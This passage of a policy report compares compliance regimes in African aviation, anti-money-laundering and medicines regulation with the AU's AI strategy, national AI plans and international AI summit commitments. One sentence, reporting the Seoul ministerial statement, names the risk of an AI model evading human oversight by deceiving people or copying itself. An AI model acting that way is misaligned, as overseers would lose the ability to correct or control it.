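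The new subject could still make up for the Malabo Convention's missing monitoring mechanism, because at least fourteen of the convention's parties belong to the APRM. Reviewers could ask each of them whether its data-protection authority is independent, how many inspectors it has and whether ministries obey it, and then publish the answers. They could ask similar questions about the testing of AI systems that governments buy. But a country's first and second reviews are ten years or more apart, so the answers would be badly out of date for most of that time. A short targeted review every year or two would suit the subject better, if funding were available.

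## Audits and shared regulators in aviation, finance and medicines

Governments that leave their data regulator without money, or never send the AU a report, can still make changes when outsiders inspect them and publish the results. Mozambique joined the Malabo Convention but still has no data-protection law. Yet in October 2025 it came off an international list of countries with weak money-laundering controls, after adding staff to its financial intelligence unit and training its police, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2025).

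Comparing one government's record across several fields keeps its wealth, constitution and politics roughly constant. This helps distinguish governments that lack the means to keep a promise from those that lack a reason to. Outside bodies score African states on aviation safety and financial crime, and African medicines regulators share staff and expertise.

### How the aviation audits work

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets safety standards for international flights. Since 1999 it has audited whether its member states apply them. ICAO inspects national regulators, not airlines, so a low score means the state is not checking its airlines properly, though an airline from that country may still be safe.

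Auditors work through a standard list of questions, 790 of them in the edition they used from 2022 to 2024. Each answer is either satisfactory or not, and a state's score, which ICAO calls "effective implementation", is

*score = satisfactory answers ÷ questions that apply to the state × 100*

A state with 420 satisfactory answers to 700 applicable questions scores 60 percent. Every question has the same weight, so a missing regulation can lower a state's score as much as a failure to inspect an airline. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety.

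The questions fall into eight groups. Five cover what a state has set up, such as laws, an aviation authority and trained staff. The other three cover how it issues licences, inspects the holders and makes them fix problems. ICAO can check much of the paperwork from its headquarters, but it usually has to visit to see how a regulator works. ICAO publishes the scores. If a regulator lets an airline or airport operate below minimum standards and so creates an immediate danger, ICAO declares a "significant safety concern" and gives the details to all its members.

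### The Abuja safety targets

African regulators had a poor reputation when the continent's aviation ministers met in Abuja, Nigeria, in July 2012. A book that the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation reviewed had rated safety oversight as good in six African states, marginal in 16 and poor in 31. One participant told Aviation Week that the European Union was banning airlines from about 25 African countries.

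The ministers' declaration, reproduced in ICAO's *Abuja Ministerial Decisions on Safety Targets* (2012), set a target of reducing Africa's accident rate to the global average by the end of 2015. States were to resolve existing significant safety concerns by July 2013. At least 19 states were to score 60 percent or more in ICAO's audits by the end of 2013, 38 by the end of 2015 and all 54 by the end of 2017. (A summary table attached to the declaration mistakenly gives "70 percent of states" as a score of 70 percent.) The African Union's Executive Council endorsed the targets in its *Decision on the Report on the Ministerial Conference on Aviation Safety*.

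States missed nearly all of these deadlines. Sundiata Post reported that only 21 had reached 60 percent by January 2016. By December 2022, 33 had, still short of the target for 2015, according to *Implementation of the Abuja Safety Targets* (2023) from the African Civil Aviation Commission (AFCAC), the AU agency that monitors the targets. Fifteen states had significant safety concerns in 2012, and ten still had them in 2014. The last of the original cases did not close until April 2022. AFCAC's *ICAO Global Safety Goals and Abuja Targets in Action* (2026) shows three states with such concerns in 2025.

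Ministers responded with harder targets. ICAO's *Revised Abuja Safety Targets and Performance Framework* (April 2024) set the target score for every state at 75 percent by 2024, 85 percent by 2026 and 95 percent by 2030. The African average was under 58 percent at the end of 2022, so most states had no realistic chance of meeting the first deadline. By May 2026 the average was 62.2 percent.

Still, the scores have risen a lot. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* compares 2014 with 2024 for the two ICAO regions that cover sub-Saharan Africa. The table shows the scores for four of the eight question groups.

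| Score in percent, 2014 → 2024 | Eastern and southern Africa | Western and central Africa | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 58.8 → 73.5 | 67.9 → 82.6 | 73.9 → 78.3 |
| Qualified staff | 31.3 → 59.8 | 34.5 → 61.0 | 48.5 → 63.2 |
| Inspecting licence holders | 33.7 → 46.4 | 34.5 → 48.5 | 58.6 → 63.1 |
| Resolving safety problems | 24.0 → 37.6 | 28.5 → 35.7 | 55.1 → 57.1 |

Averaged across all eight groups, each African region gained about 19 points, while the world gained about 7. The African regions had more room to improve, but they also improved on inspections, which a government can't fix by passing a law.

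The accident figures are much less encouraging. Freight News reported that in 2012 Africa had about 3 percent of global traffic but 13 of the world's 75 accidents, nearly six times its share. In 2025 its rate was 7.86 accidents per million flights against 1.32 worldwide, again about six times as high, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. The African rate was down from 12.13 in 2024, but the number of accidents fell from 11 to 7, which could easily be luck. AFCAC gives a much lower rate of 3.39, on a different measure.

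Better oversight may take years to reduce accidents. The audits also assess regulators, while many accidents involve small operators. Five of Africa's seven accidents in 2025 involved turboprops, which mostly fly short routes. Another Abuja target was for every African airline to pass IATA's own safety audit by the end of 2015. Worldwide, airlines that have passed it have 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for the rest. Part of that gap exists because well-run airlines are more likely to seek and pass an audit.

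### Technical help and foreign bans

African states received a lot of help with aviation. ICAO, the EU and the African Development Bank paid for or ran assistance programmes, and a cooperative scheme lends inspectors from one African state to another. According to BusinessDay, AFCAC's secretary-general told a 2026 conference that 36 safety missions to 14 African countries had raised the continental average from 56 to 62 percent. She has an interest in crediting the missions, but ICAO's scores rose most for staffing and the organisation of regulators, where such help should show up first.

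Scores for resolving safety problems remain below 40 percent in both regions, and this was also the weakest group of questions worldwide. To score well, a regulator has to make airlines and airports correct faults, and sometimes stop them from operating, which may anger a minister or a state-owned airline. A lack of resources could also contribute to the low scores, since inspectors have to find a problem before anybody can fix it.

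Under the Abuja targets, states whose safety oversight was too weak for their air traffic were supposed to delegate some functions to a regional safety organisation or another state. By the end of 2022, none had used a regional organisation for this. The 2024 targets list "reluctance to delegate safety oversight functions" among the obstacles. Governments were evidently more willing to accept visiting inspectors, who leave the final decision with the national authority.

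The EU's list of banned airlines, begun in 2006, adds a penalty. The EU can ban every airline from a country whose regulator fails in its duties, according to the European Commission's *EU Air Safety List*. That gives even well-run airlines a reason to lobby for a better regulator. By June 2026 the list included 154 airlines, 126 of them from 16 countries with weak regulators, according to Le360's *Air Express Algeria banned from European airspace over safety concerns*. About a dozen of the 16 countries are African, roughly half the number the Abuja participant remembered.

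The European Commission believes that countries under scrutiny improve their oversight to keep their airlines off the EU Air Safety List. Some evidence fits this, as Flight Safety Foundation's *EC Removes Carriers from Benin and Mozambique from Blacklist* (2017) reports that the EU lifted its bans on carriers from those two countries in 2017. Listing also deters customers. Only 8 percent of Europeans would go ahead with a booking on a listed airline, according to a survey in the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026).

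But the threat of an EU ban did not stop Tanzania's oversight from failing, and the EU banned all Tanzanian airlines in 2025 (TrendsnAfrica (2025)). Liberia, Sierra Leone and Equatorial Guinea have been on the EU's list since its first edition. Their airlines have little business in Europe, so a ban probably loses them little. A banned airline can keep selling seats to Europe by renting an aircraft and crew from an approved one, which protects passengers but weakens the penalty.

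African ministers complained in Abuja that the bans were unilateral and harmed their economies, and hinted at retaliation against European airlines. Flight Safety Foundation (2009) quoted a retired American regulator who also objected, saying nobody knew the criteria for the bans. The foundation had opposed blacklists at first, though its president conceded that airlines with many recent accidents were hard to defend.

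Nigeria's aviation safety score is probably the best single result. It rose from 70.23 to 91.45 percent in 2026, against a global average of 70.4, according to allAfrica's *Faan to Keep Momentum After Nigeria's Record Aviation Safety Score* (2026). The increase came from a validation mission, which checks whether a state has fixed earlier failures. A full audit would be a harder test because it would also look for new failures.

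### Money-laundering reviews and the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. In its mutual evaluations, assessors from other countries read a country's laws, visit it, and interview officials and banks. They then grade the country on 40 recommendations, which mostly concern laws and powers, and separately on 11 outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers.

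South Africa is a member of the FATF. Most other African states belong to regional bodies that use the same method, such as GIABA in West Africa and ESAAMLG in eastern and southern Africa. A country with poor results gets time to improve. If it does not improve enough, its government agrees an action plan with deadlines, and the FATF puts it on a public list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", usually called the grey list. The FATF keeps a separate list of the most serious cases and asks its members to apply extra checks or countermeasures to those countries.

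When the FATF grey-lists a country, any cost comes mostly from banks and investors, who may decide for themselves that the country is risky or expensive to deal with. The FATF does not ask banks to apply extra checks to grey-listed countries.

South Africa did poorly in its evaluation, published in October 2021. In December 2022 it enacted two laws. One amended five existing acts, partly so that the authorities could find out who really owns companies and trusts, and the other strengthened the law on terrorism. The FATF listed the country anyway in February 2023. Nigeria was listed at the same time, although it had replaced its money-laundering and terrorism laws in May 2022.

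Both countries therefore passed their laws before the listing, while their governments were trying to avoid it. South Africa's action plan then dealt mainly with practice. The country had to show a sustained increase in investigations and prosecutions of complex money laundering, more police requests for financial intelligence, and penalties for companies that hid their owners. The FATF removed both countries from the list in October 2025, after 32 months, along with Mozambique and Burkina Faso. Global Finance's *FATF Removes 4 Countries From Watchlist* reports that assessors visited before the decision.

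The FATF's statement is more explicit about staffing in the two poorer countries. Burkina Faso gave its financial intelligence unit more staff, training and money, and strengthened its supervisors. Mozambique funded its supervisors and the officials who collect data on company ownership.

Eight other African states were still on the list in October 2025. Cameroon, the Democratic Republic of Congo and South Sudan had missed every deadline. South Sudan joined the list in June 2021 and still lacked a fully working financial intelligence unit more than four years later. Threatening its banking links could achieve little if the state had too few trained people to respond, though the FATF also asked it for stronger political commitment.

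### Whether listing changes conduct

The political scientist Julia Morse found that countries on the FATF's list made terrorist financing a crime sooner than comparable countries that were not on it, and that the effect was stronger in countries that depended more on international finance. This supports the idea that markets can enforce a rule without a formal penalty. But she measured when countries passed laws, and passing a law is easier than securing a conviction.

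A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. That would be a large penalty, but countries are often listed when investors have other reasons to leave, so grey-listing may not explain the whole drop. Investors also expected removal from the list to help, and Bloomberg's *South Africa, Nigeria Exit Watchdog's Dirty Money List* (2025) described it as a boost to remittances and foreign investment.

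Critics such as the political scientist Jason Sharman object that poor countries copy these rules to satisfy outsiders, at considerable cost, with little evidence that money laundering falls. The FATF's 11 outcomes partly address this objection, because a government can't get off the list just by passing laws. But prosecutors can also bring more cases to satisfy an assessor, and the FATF gives no figures in its statement for the increases it praises. Nobody has a reliable measure of how much money criminals launder, so the effect on crime is unknown.

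A stronger objection is that listing harms poor countries. A bank in London may find it cheaper to drop all its customers in a listed country than to examine each one, which hurts families who depend on remittances. The FATF tells governments not to disrupt remittances or humanitarian aid, and says its standards are not meant to lead banks to cut off whole classes of customers, but banks make their own commercial decisions. Governments can also use the rules as an excuse to restrict charities, and the FATF has told Kenya to make sure its controls do not disrupt legitimate ones.

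### Shared review of medicines

A medicines regulator needs pharmacists, statisticians and factory inspectors to decide whether a drug is safe and effective enough to sell, and many African states have too few of them. In 2009 the AU launched the African Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation programme to align requirements and let regulators share the work. GIZ's *African Medicines Agency Debuts at the African Union Summit* describes more than a decade of this work before the continental agency took over.

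The southern African medicines regulators of Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began reviewing medicines together in 2013. A company submits the same file to each country where it wants to sell. One regulator writes the first assessment, another checks it, and the group then meets to agree on a recommendation and a list of questions for the company. Each country still makes its own final decision. Namibia has not managed to pass a data-protection law, but it was a founding member of this group even though no treaty obliged it to take part. It benefited from other countries' experts on each medicine it helped to review.

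The AU adopted a treaty for a permanent African Medicines Agency in February 2019, and it entered into force less than three years later, in November 2021. The Malabo Convention, which also needed 15 ratifications, took almost nine years. By mid-2026, 33 states had ratified the medicines treaty, 6 had only signed it and 16 had done neither, according to Health Policy Watch's *Thirty-nine of the AU's 55 Member States Are Now Aligned*. Kenya, which is still deciding on the Malabo Convention, was among the latest to ratify the medicines treaty.

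The African Medicines Agency took much longer to set up. It opened its headquarters in Kigali, Rwanda, in November 2024 and got its first director-general, Delese Mimi Darko, in June 2025, according to *African Medicines Agency (African Union)* by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's medicines regulator. The European Commission gave 10 million euros to help set up the African agency, and EMA paid for a pilot of its assessment procedures. The older harmonisation programme formally handed over its work in January 2026.

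So far the agency has mostly done organisational work and tested procedures. It brought together the heads of national regulators in January 2026, and The Pharma Letter's *Africa's drug regulator* (2026) reported that the agency's first procedures were being tested that month. It also plans to improve oversight of clinical trials and checks on medicines already on sale, according to ENA's *AMA Urges All 55 AU Member States to Ratify Treaty* (2026). Darko warned that the agency's reach would be limited with fewer than 35 ratifications. It is too early to know whether the agency gets medicines to patients faster than the older programme did.

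### Comparing the regimes

The table sets these regimes beside the Malabo Convention.

| | Aviation audits | Money-laundering reviews | Shared medicines review | Malabo Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | ICAO auditors | Assessors from other governments | Regulators check medicines together; nobody scores states | Nobody yet |
| How specific the standard is | 790 questions in the 2020 edition | 40 recommendations, 11 outcomes and a dated plan | Common technical requirements for each medicine | Clear on regulators, vague on cybercrime |
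| Results published | Yes, scores by state | Yes, reports and a list | No scores of states | No |
| Help offered | Training and visiting inspectors | Training and support, partly through regional bodies | Other countries' experts; European money | Some drafting advice |
| Consequence of failure | Possible EU ban on a country's airlines | Costlier banking and lost investment | Slower access to medicines | None so far |
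| What changed | Scores rose about 19 points in ten years; accident rate still about six times the world's | Four African states left the list in October 2025; three others missed all their deadlines | Joint reviews since 2013; 33 ratifications of the treaty | Most parties with a data law had it before joining |

Nigeria and South Africa have done little with the Malabo Convention, and a general lack of state capacity can't explain why. Both have strong aviation regulators by ICAO's measure, and both completed demanding financial reforms in under three years. But a capable state can still have an underfunded data regulator, since many depend on a ministry's budget, whereas an aviation authority can often fund itself from airline and passenger fees. At least 28 African states had an effectively autonomous aviation authority by the end of 2022, so governments will accept an independent regulator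 in some fields.

The effect of audits is much harder to separate from that of penalties, because aviation and finance have both. Accident investigation offers a partial test, because ICAO scores it and publishes the results, but the EU bans rest mainly on how states supervise airlines. IATA found that African states completed only 19 percent of the accident reports they owed for 2019 to 2023, compared with 63 percent worldwide. Accident investigation is also the weakest area that ICAO audits in Africa, according to AFCAC's figures. This suggests that publishing a score does little without a further consequence, which fits the record of the African Peer Review Mechanism. But accident investigation is the weakest area worldwide too, so cost and difficulty may explain part of the result.

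Another problem is that the EU and the FATF list countries when their records are at their worst, and some would have improved anyway. A fairer test would compare listed countries with others that only just escaped listing.

Compliance also carries more political risk in some fields than in others, which is the biggest obstacle to applying these results to data protection. Burkina Faso's military rulers held on to power despite the AU's suspension, yet they carried out the FATF's plan. Hiring financial analysts cost them some money, but an election could have removed them from office. An independent data regulator is riskier for a government than hiring analysts but less risky than an election, because it could stop security services from using personal data as they like. Published scores and a threat to trade might therefore get a government to fund such a regulator but not to obey it.

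## African commitments on AI up to late 2026

The Executive Council, the African Union's body of ministers, adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in Accra, Ghana, in July 2024. The strategy isn't a treaty, so states don't sign or ratify it, and it creates no legal duties for them to breach. Governments that ignore it face neither published scores nor lost trade.

That made the strategy quick to produce. Communications ministers called for a working group on AI in 2019 and approved an outline in November 2023. The AU Commission held online consultations in April 2024, and ministers adopted the strategy three months later. But no parliament had to debate it and no finance ministry had to agree to fund it, so governments may feel as little ownership of it as Friel thought they felt of the AU's democracy treaties.

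### What governments and the Commission are supposed to do

The strategy runs from 2025 to 2030 and has 15 action areas. Most are about spreading AI in areas such as farming, health and schools, or building the means to use it, such as data centres, skills, start-ups and investment. Three deal mainly with controlling AI: regulation, ethical principles, and technical standards for safety. *Strategy as governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2026) finds the same emphasis on opportunities in African AI policies generally.

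Member states should write national AI strategies, set up bodies to govern AI, train specialists, raise money at home and develop rules for the safety problems of advanced systems. The text sets no deadline for any particular government. Under it, states should first enact and enforce the laws that already apply to AI, including those on personal data, cybersecurity and consumer protection. Data laws will therefore matter a great deal, as Akana and King'ori expect in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, and so will the weaknesses of the regulators who apply them.

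The Commission's own tasks are to write a five-year implementation plan, sponsor African research on the risks of AI, raise money, and host an annual conference on AI safety and security. The strategy includes no budget, though it proposes a regional fund and two financing forums before 2030.

The work has two phases. In 2025 and 2026 the AU and its members should create governance frameworks and national strategies, train staff and set up an advisory board. After a mid-term review in 2027, the core projects start in 2028, which leaves about three years for them.

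States are to evaluate their own progress, including budgets and targets, and the AU plans to show the results on an online dashboard. It also plans an African AI readiness index, which would track each state's progress in the priority areas of its own national strategy. A government that promised little could score well on the index without changing much, which is the weakness Downs saw in shallow treaties.

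### Which promised bodies exist

It is hard to tell from outside how much of the first phase the AU has completed, even though that phase ends this month. EU-Africa Chamber's *African Union Champions Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa’s Socioeconomic Transformation* describes the AU as already supporting governments through its five-year plan. The readiness index was still only planned in May 2026, according to *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. (The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries.)

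Other organisations have set up bodies with names or roles similar to the AU's, which makes the AU's progress easy to overstate. In April 2025, ministers and officials meeting in Kigali signed the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which endorsed an Africa AI Council. The council comes under Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital policy, though the AU Commission co-chairs the steering committee in charge. The Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, lists an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security among its projects, but this is not the centre the AU promised.

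| Promise in the strategy | Due | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year implementation plan | No date | Apparently in use |
| Advisory board on AI | 2025–2026 | Unclear; the Africa AI Council does related work |
| Centre of excellence on AI safety and security | 2025–2026 | Unclear; a research organisation runs a similar hub |
| Regional AI Ethics Board | No date | Unclear |
| Annual conference on AI safety and security | Every year | Unclear |
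| African AI readiness index | No date | Still planned in May |
| Mid-term review | 2027 | Planned |

The AU's own documents may be part of the problem. Its development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, has a separate plan for the same years, the *AI Roadmap for Africa*. The Bennett School at the University of Cambridge (2025) reviewed 99 AU documents and found overlapping drafts and fragmented coordination on AI. Most of the documents were general digital policies or communiqués, and few dealt specifically with AI.

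### What the strategy says about AI safety

The strategy's section on safety is mostly about computer security. It describes safe systems as ones that keep out unauthorised people, don't leak data, and have operators who find and contain breaches quickly. The section also cites a British government paper on generative AI and lists wider dangers, including fraud and cyberattacks, synthetic media that weaken trust in government, and physical harm as AI enters critical infrastructure and military systems.

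The military passage goes furthest, describing how an AI system could wrongly predict a conflict and lead a government to raise its readiness for war. A neighbour that saw this would raise its own readiness, which would seem to confirm the original prediction. The chapter on global governance mentions existential risk as a subject on which the Commission should lead Africa's participation in world debates.

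The section does not require AI models to pass any test before use. The closest thing to oversight of advanced models is the proposed Ethics Board, which would review applications from research groups that want to build large new systems likely to affect African societies. The strategy does not mention a power to reject them. Foreign companies build most such systems and would have little reason to apply.

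Some smaller proposals look more useful for a state with few inspectors because they would let outsiders do some of the checking. One is a public register of the AI systems in use in each country, listing the people they may affect, any incidents, and how to complain. Another is to reward people who find faults in AI systems. The register, however, depends on ministries admitting what they use.

The Malabo Convention may impose a stronger safety duty than the strategy does. The older treaty binds its parties to a rule on independent security assessments of digital products, which presumably include AI software, while the strategy only encourages such assessments.

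### The Africa AI Governance Index

The best continental survey of what governments have done is the Africa AI Governance Index, which Lawyers Hub, a digital-law organisation in Nairobi, launched in July 2026. Lawyers Hub's *Bridging the Gap* reports that 97 researchers working in their home countries scored 54 states on 80 indicators each, and linked every score to evidence that others can check.

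In every sub-region, states scored highest on strategy and lowest on implementation. About 15 states had adopted a formal AI framework and 24 more were drafting one, leaving about 15 with neither. Budgets reserved by law, independent oversight bodies and ways of measuring results were rare. Lawyers Hub also found that none of the national strategies it assessed covered the working conditions of Africans who label data for AI companies.

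The index groups its indicators into eight weighted pillars. The weights affect a country's total but not the main finding, which compares one pillar with another. As an example of such weighting, a separate Ghanaian index with almost the same name, also built on 80 indicators and eight pillars, gives 15 percent of the total to strategy and 10 percent to implementation, according to Kessben Online's *African AI Governance Index Launches First Continental Intelligence Platform* (February 2026).

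Suppose a country scores 90 on strategy, 10 on implementation and 40 on everything else. Under the Ghanaian weights its total is

*0.15 × 90 + 0.10 × 10 + 0.75 × 40 = 44.5*

A country that scores 50 on both strategy and implementation, and 40 on everything else, gets 42.5. The country with the better document ranks higher, even though it has done much less. With equal weights, the two countries would tie.

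The gap between strategy and implementation is probably real but may be smaller than it looks. Published strategies are easy to find, while budgets and staff lists may be secret or scattered, so some low scores could reflect missing evidence. Most of the strategies are also only a few years old. The 97 people who gave the scores mostly rated their own countries, and some may have been stricter than others.

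The gap between adopting AI frameworks and applying them also exists outside Africa. The Global Index on Responsible AI 2026, which covers countries worldwide, found evidence of implementation in only 55 percent of cases where a framework was active, according to EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. Africa still scored lower overall, averaging 21.79 out of 100 against about 35 for the world, as Le360's *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* reports.

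The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* draws on a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026 with officials and experts from 12 African countries. They described AI projects that lose their funding and technical support after the pilot stage, skilled staff who move abroad, and ministries whose responsibilities for AI are still unclear. Most of their countries had regulators with relevant powers, but few could assess risks specific to AI.

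This supports the index, since the people describing the problems included those responsible for solving them. But officials speaking in front of development agencies have more reason to mention a lack of money than a lack of political will. The two sources also share a backer in AFD, the French development agency, which helped organise the workshop and supported another Lawyers Hub report, on cooperation between Africa and Europe, that reached the same conclusion about implementation.

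### South Africa, Zimbabwe, Kenya and Ghana

South Africa, which has more capacity than most of its neighbours, published a framework for its AI policy in 2024 and a full draft in April 2026. Whitehead (2026), in *South Africa's Draft national AI policy*, called the draft a turning point for organisations that develop or use AI. The government withdrew the draft the same month, after it emerged that it contained AI-generated academic and legal references.

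South Africa was still at the framework stage in early December, according to *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans* (Williams, 2026). The government's failure to check its own footnotes was embarrassing, and it would also have found it hard to check a company's safety claims. South Africa has met demanding standards in other fields, so the cause looks like carelessness more than a lack of capacity.

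Zimbabwe launched a national AI strategy in 2026 that planned an ambitious set of new institutions, but none of them was operating by the middle of the year. It is too early to call this a failure, because few governments could staff several new bodies within months. A better test will be whether the next budgets fund them.

Kenya published an AI strategy for 2025 to 2030, then a roadmap for carrying it out that includes some targets outsiders can check. The government aims to lay more than 100,000 km of optical fibre by 2027 and connect 1,450 sub-counties, after earlier phases that reached all 47 counties. However, the fibre programme was already in its third phase and would probably have continued without an AI strategy, so counting it as implementation would introduce the same selection effect seen with data-protection laws.

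Kenya's AI bill is more demanding. It would create an AI commissioner and sort AI systems by risk, much as the European Union's AI Act does. allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026) reports that Ethiopia has also tabled a draft law. A law can create duties that a strategy can't, but Kenya's data regulator is already short of money, and a new commissioner would compete with it for treasury funds.

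Governments can move quickly when AI brings in revenue. In February 2026 Ghana's tax authority began using software at Tema port that flags suspicious import declarations by comparing them with world prices. Customs revenue rose from 2.4 billion to 3.6 billion cedis within weeks, according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Governance Gap* (2026). Some of that rise may have come from ordinary changes in trade. Still, the software gave the treasury a direct return, which an office for auditing such software would not do.

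### Did the continental strategy cause the national ones?

Williams describes Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda as turning the AU's guidance into national action, but Rwanda published its policy before the AU's strategy existed. Mauritius published Africa's first national strategy in 2018, six years before the AU's. The adoption years in the table come from the OECD.

| Year | States adopting a national AI strategy | Number |
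|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mauritius | 1 |
| 2020 | Egypt | 1 |
| 2022 | Rwanda, Tunisia | 2 |
| 2023 | Benin, Ghana, Senegal | 3 |
| 2024 | Algeria, Ethiopia, Mauritania, Zambia | 4 |
| 2025 | Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Lesotho, Libya, Nigeria | 5 |
| 2026, to April | Zimbabwe | 1 |

These dates are rough. The OECD lists Zimbabwe under both 2023 and 2026, and the table uses 2026 because the government launched its strategy then. The OECD also lists Lesotho as both an adopter and a country still drafting. The AU dates Algeria's strategy to 2021, and Ghana formally launched a strategy only in 2026. But the seven states in the table up to 2023 are the same seven that Okolo (2024), in *Reforming data regulation to advance AI governance in Africa*, named as having drafted strategies by then.

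The yearly number rose by one each year from 2022 to 2025, with no jump after the AU's strategy of July 2024. If the strategy had pushed many governments into acting, the rise in 2025 should have been larger. The strategy may still have kept the number rising when it would otherwise have levelled off, and the numbers are too small to rule that out.

An annex to the AU's strategy lists the states that had already adopted strategies or taken significant steps towards one by mid-2024. Of the ten states dated 2024 or later in the table, five were on that list: Algeria, Ethiopia, Kenya, Mauritania and Nigeria. The AU's strategy could have prompted at most the other five, and Zambia may have finished its own before July. Drafting was also under way well before the AU acted. Plantinga, Shilongo and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa*, were already studying several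 countries' strategies and ethics frameworks in 2023.

Governments outside Africa were also writing national AI strategies, without any African text to follow. By the AU's count, 67 countries wrote one between 2017 and 2023, and UNESCO, Germany and other donors were helping African governments with theirs. Influence also ran from national governments to the AU, as it had with the Malabo Convention, because the AU's drafters could read the early national strategies. CIPIT describes the AU as seeking a harmonised approach after Senegal, Benin, Egypt, Rwanda and Mauritius had acted.

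The AU strategy may still be influencing states that started late. Gabon was finalising a strategy for 2026 to 2030 at the end of November (Whitehead, 2026, *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*). Like the AU's strategy, Gabon's and Kenya's both end in 2030. But 2030 is also the deadline for the United Nations' development goals, so many government plans end then. Comparing the texts would give better evidence, especially if the late starters had copied something unusual from the AU, such as its Ethics Board.

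### Texts from East and West Africa

Lawyers Hub argues that most African states are too small to control their own computing power, data systems and AI rules, and that neighbouring states should do so together. This makes sense where members get something they couldn't afford alone, as the southern African medicines regulators did by sharing assessors.

East African Community ministers made a declaration on AI in 2026, and the community has adopted a regional AI fund and a framework for coordination. Its regional AI strategy is a draft, so it binds nobody. The community's Council of Ministers can bind members through regulations and directives, but a declaration is neither. The fund may matter more than the declaration if governments pay into it.

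In July 2026, six West African countries agreed on an AI framework. Such a framework normally creates no legal duties unless governments turn it into a treaty or write it into national law, and the six governments can't bind the other members of ECOWAS. Lawyers Hub sees West Africa's main advantage as legal, because ECOWAS has the only binding regional data rules on the continent. But some members ignored those rules for a long time, so that advantage is easy to overrate.

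### A common position for world negotiations

The AU's AI strategy may help African governments in international negotiations even if it has changed little within Africa. Before the AU adopted it, Musoni (2024), in *Envisioning Africa's AI governance landscape in 2024*, argued that a continental strategy could state clearly how African countries approach AI. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, treats the strategy as a way for governments to coordinate their positions before international negotiations reach their final stages. The strategy was written partly for this purpose, and it proposes a coordinating body led by the Commission and workshops to agree African positions before major global events.

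A non-binding strategy is better suited to helping governments agree on a shared position than to changing national policy. Agreement requires diplomacy but no inspections, and governments can support a shared demand without spending much. The Kigali declaration shows how easily they can agree. Its signatories promised national policies in line with the AU's strategy, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Delegates at the Global AI Summit on Africa signed the Africa Declaration*. African Business' *Africa stakes its claim in global AI governance* (2026) counts 49 countries that endorsed the declaration, and other accounts give 52. Either figure is about three times the number that joined the Malabo Convention in a decade.

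African governments seem to be taking a larger part in talks on AI governance. Musoni and Mabika write in *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules* that Africa moved from bystander to active participant in 2025. But African states are still largely absent from the OECD bodies that set widely used AI standards, which may limit their influence.

It is also unclear how African the common position is. Effoduh (2026) argues in *Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa* that the AU and national strategies import outside models with little adaptation to African legal traditions. In *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa*, Okolo, Abiero and Musoni trace how European law, rivalry between the United States and China, and international summits have shaped African rules. Borrowed ideas can still serve African interests, and the AU strategy's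 concern with African languages and local data is not simply European. But if African negotiators mostly repeat what Europe already wants, their agreement adds votes to the European position without changing it.

The case for the diplomatic view rests mostly on argument so far. It would be much stronger if African governments had taken a specific proposal from the strategy into a negotiation, defended it together and got it into the final text.

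## AI safety commitments for states with weak oversight

African governments could already make a specific proposal on AI in several international forums. Since November 2023, governments have issued joint texts at four AI summits. The United Nations has begun an annual dialogue on governing AI, and Britain hopes to conclude another agreement in 2027. None of these carries a penalty for a state that breaks its commitments. The record of unenforced African Union treaties is therefore a reasonable guide to how African governments would treat such promises, but a much poorer guide to how the United States and China would.

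### The promises on offer

At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union agreed in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) that "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, could cause catastrophic harm. They resolved to study the risks together and to base national policies on them, while accepting that approaches may differ with national circumstances. That makes the declaration almost impossible to breach, because a government that does nothing can argue that its circumstances did not require action.

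Ministers went further in Seoul six months later. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024) describes two severe risks: a model that helps non-state groups acquire chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The joint statement from that summit (AI Action Summit, 2025) contains no thresholds. China signed it, but the United States and Britain did not.

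The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 (Fortune, 2026) but gave up very little. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the text (AI Impact Summit, 2026), and governments mostly "take note of" platforms and guidelines that others have prepared. The number of countries endorsing the summit texts rose from 28 at Bletchley to 90 in New Delhi, while the texts' coverage of severe risks shrank. They also expanded to cover energy, jobs and development, which probably attracted some of the newcomers.

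The network of AI safety institutes involves more practical work. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records that ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul, which backed such a network. The network launched that November with Kenya as its only African founding member. Members test the same models with a common method, each in different languages, and compare results, as a researcher from Australia's science agency explained at a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. One of these exercises included Kiswahili. A member that drops out faces no penalty, but its languages may go untested, so Kenya has some reason to keep taking part.

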